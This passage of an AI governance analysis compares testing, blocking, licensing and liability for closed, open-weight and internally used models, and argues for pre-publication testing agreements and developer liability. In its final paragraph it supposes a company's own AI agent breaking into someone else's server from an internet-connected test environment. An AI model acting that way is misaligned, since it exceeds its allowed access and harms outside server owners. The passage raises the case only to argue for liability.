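| Testing | Can prevent harm before publication, but only warn of it afterwards | Officials can test a public model themselves | Needs evaluators with access to the company |
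| Power to block | Can stop hosts but not existing copies | Can stop local services but not downloads | Works if officials find out in time |
| Licensing | Works only before publication | Can control local sales but not downloads | Works only if it covers training or internal use |
| Liability | Weak when an attacker has altered the model | Damages may be hard to collect | Fairly strong when outsiders suffer harm |

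Making a developer wait for approval before publishing weights is worthwhile only if the model would add a dangerous ability that isn't already available. If Moonshot has already published an equivalent model, stopping Amazon from publishing Ergo would mostly hurt Amazon and its customers. An agreement between the United States and China on testing before publication would be worth far more than either country's rules alone. Without one, governments need to use the months before an open model catches up to strengthen their defences.

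Liability suits internal use better than it suits most releases. When a company's own agent breaks into somebody's server, the developer built the agent, ran it and kept the records, with no customer giving it bad instructions or criminal altering the model. Criminal prosecution would be harder because American computer-crime law generally requires intent. A law that made developers pay for break-ins by agents under their control would give them a good reason to check whether a test environment was connected to the internet.
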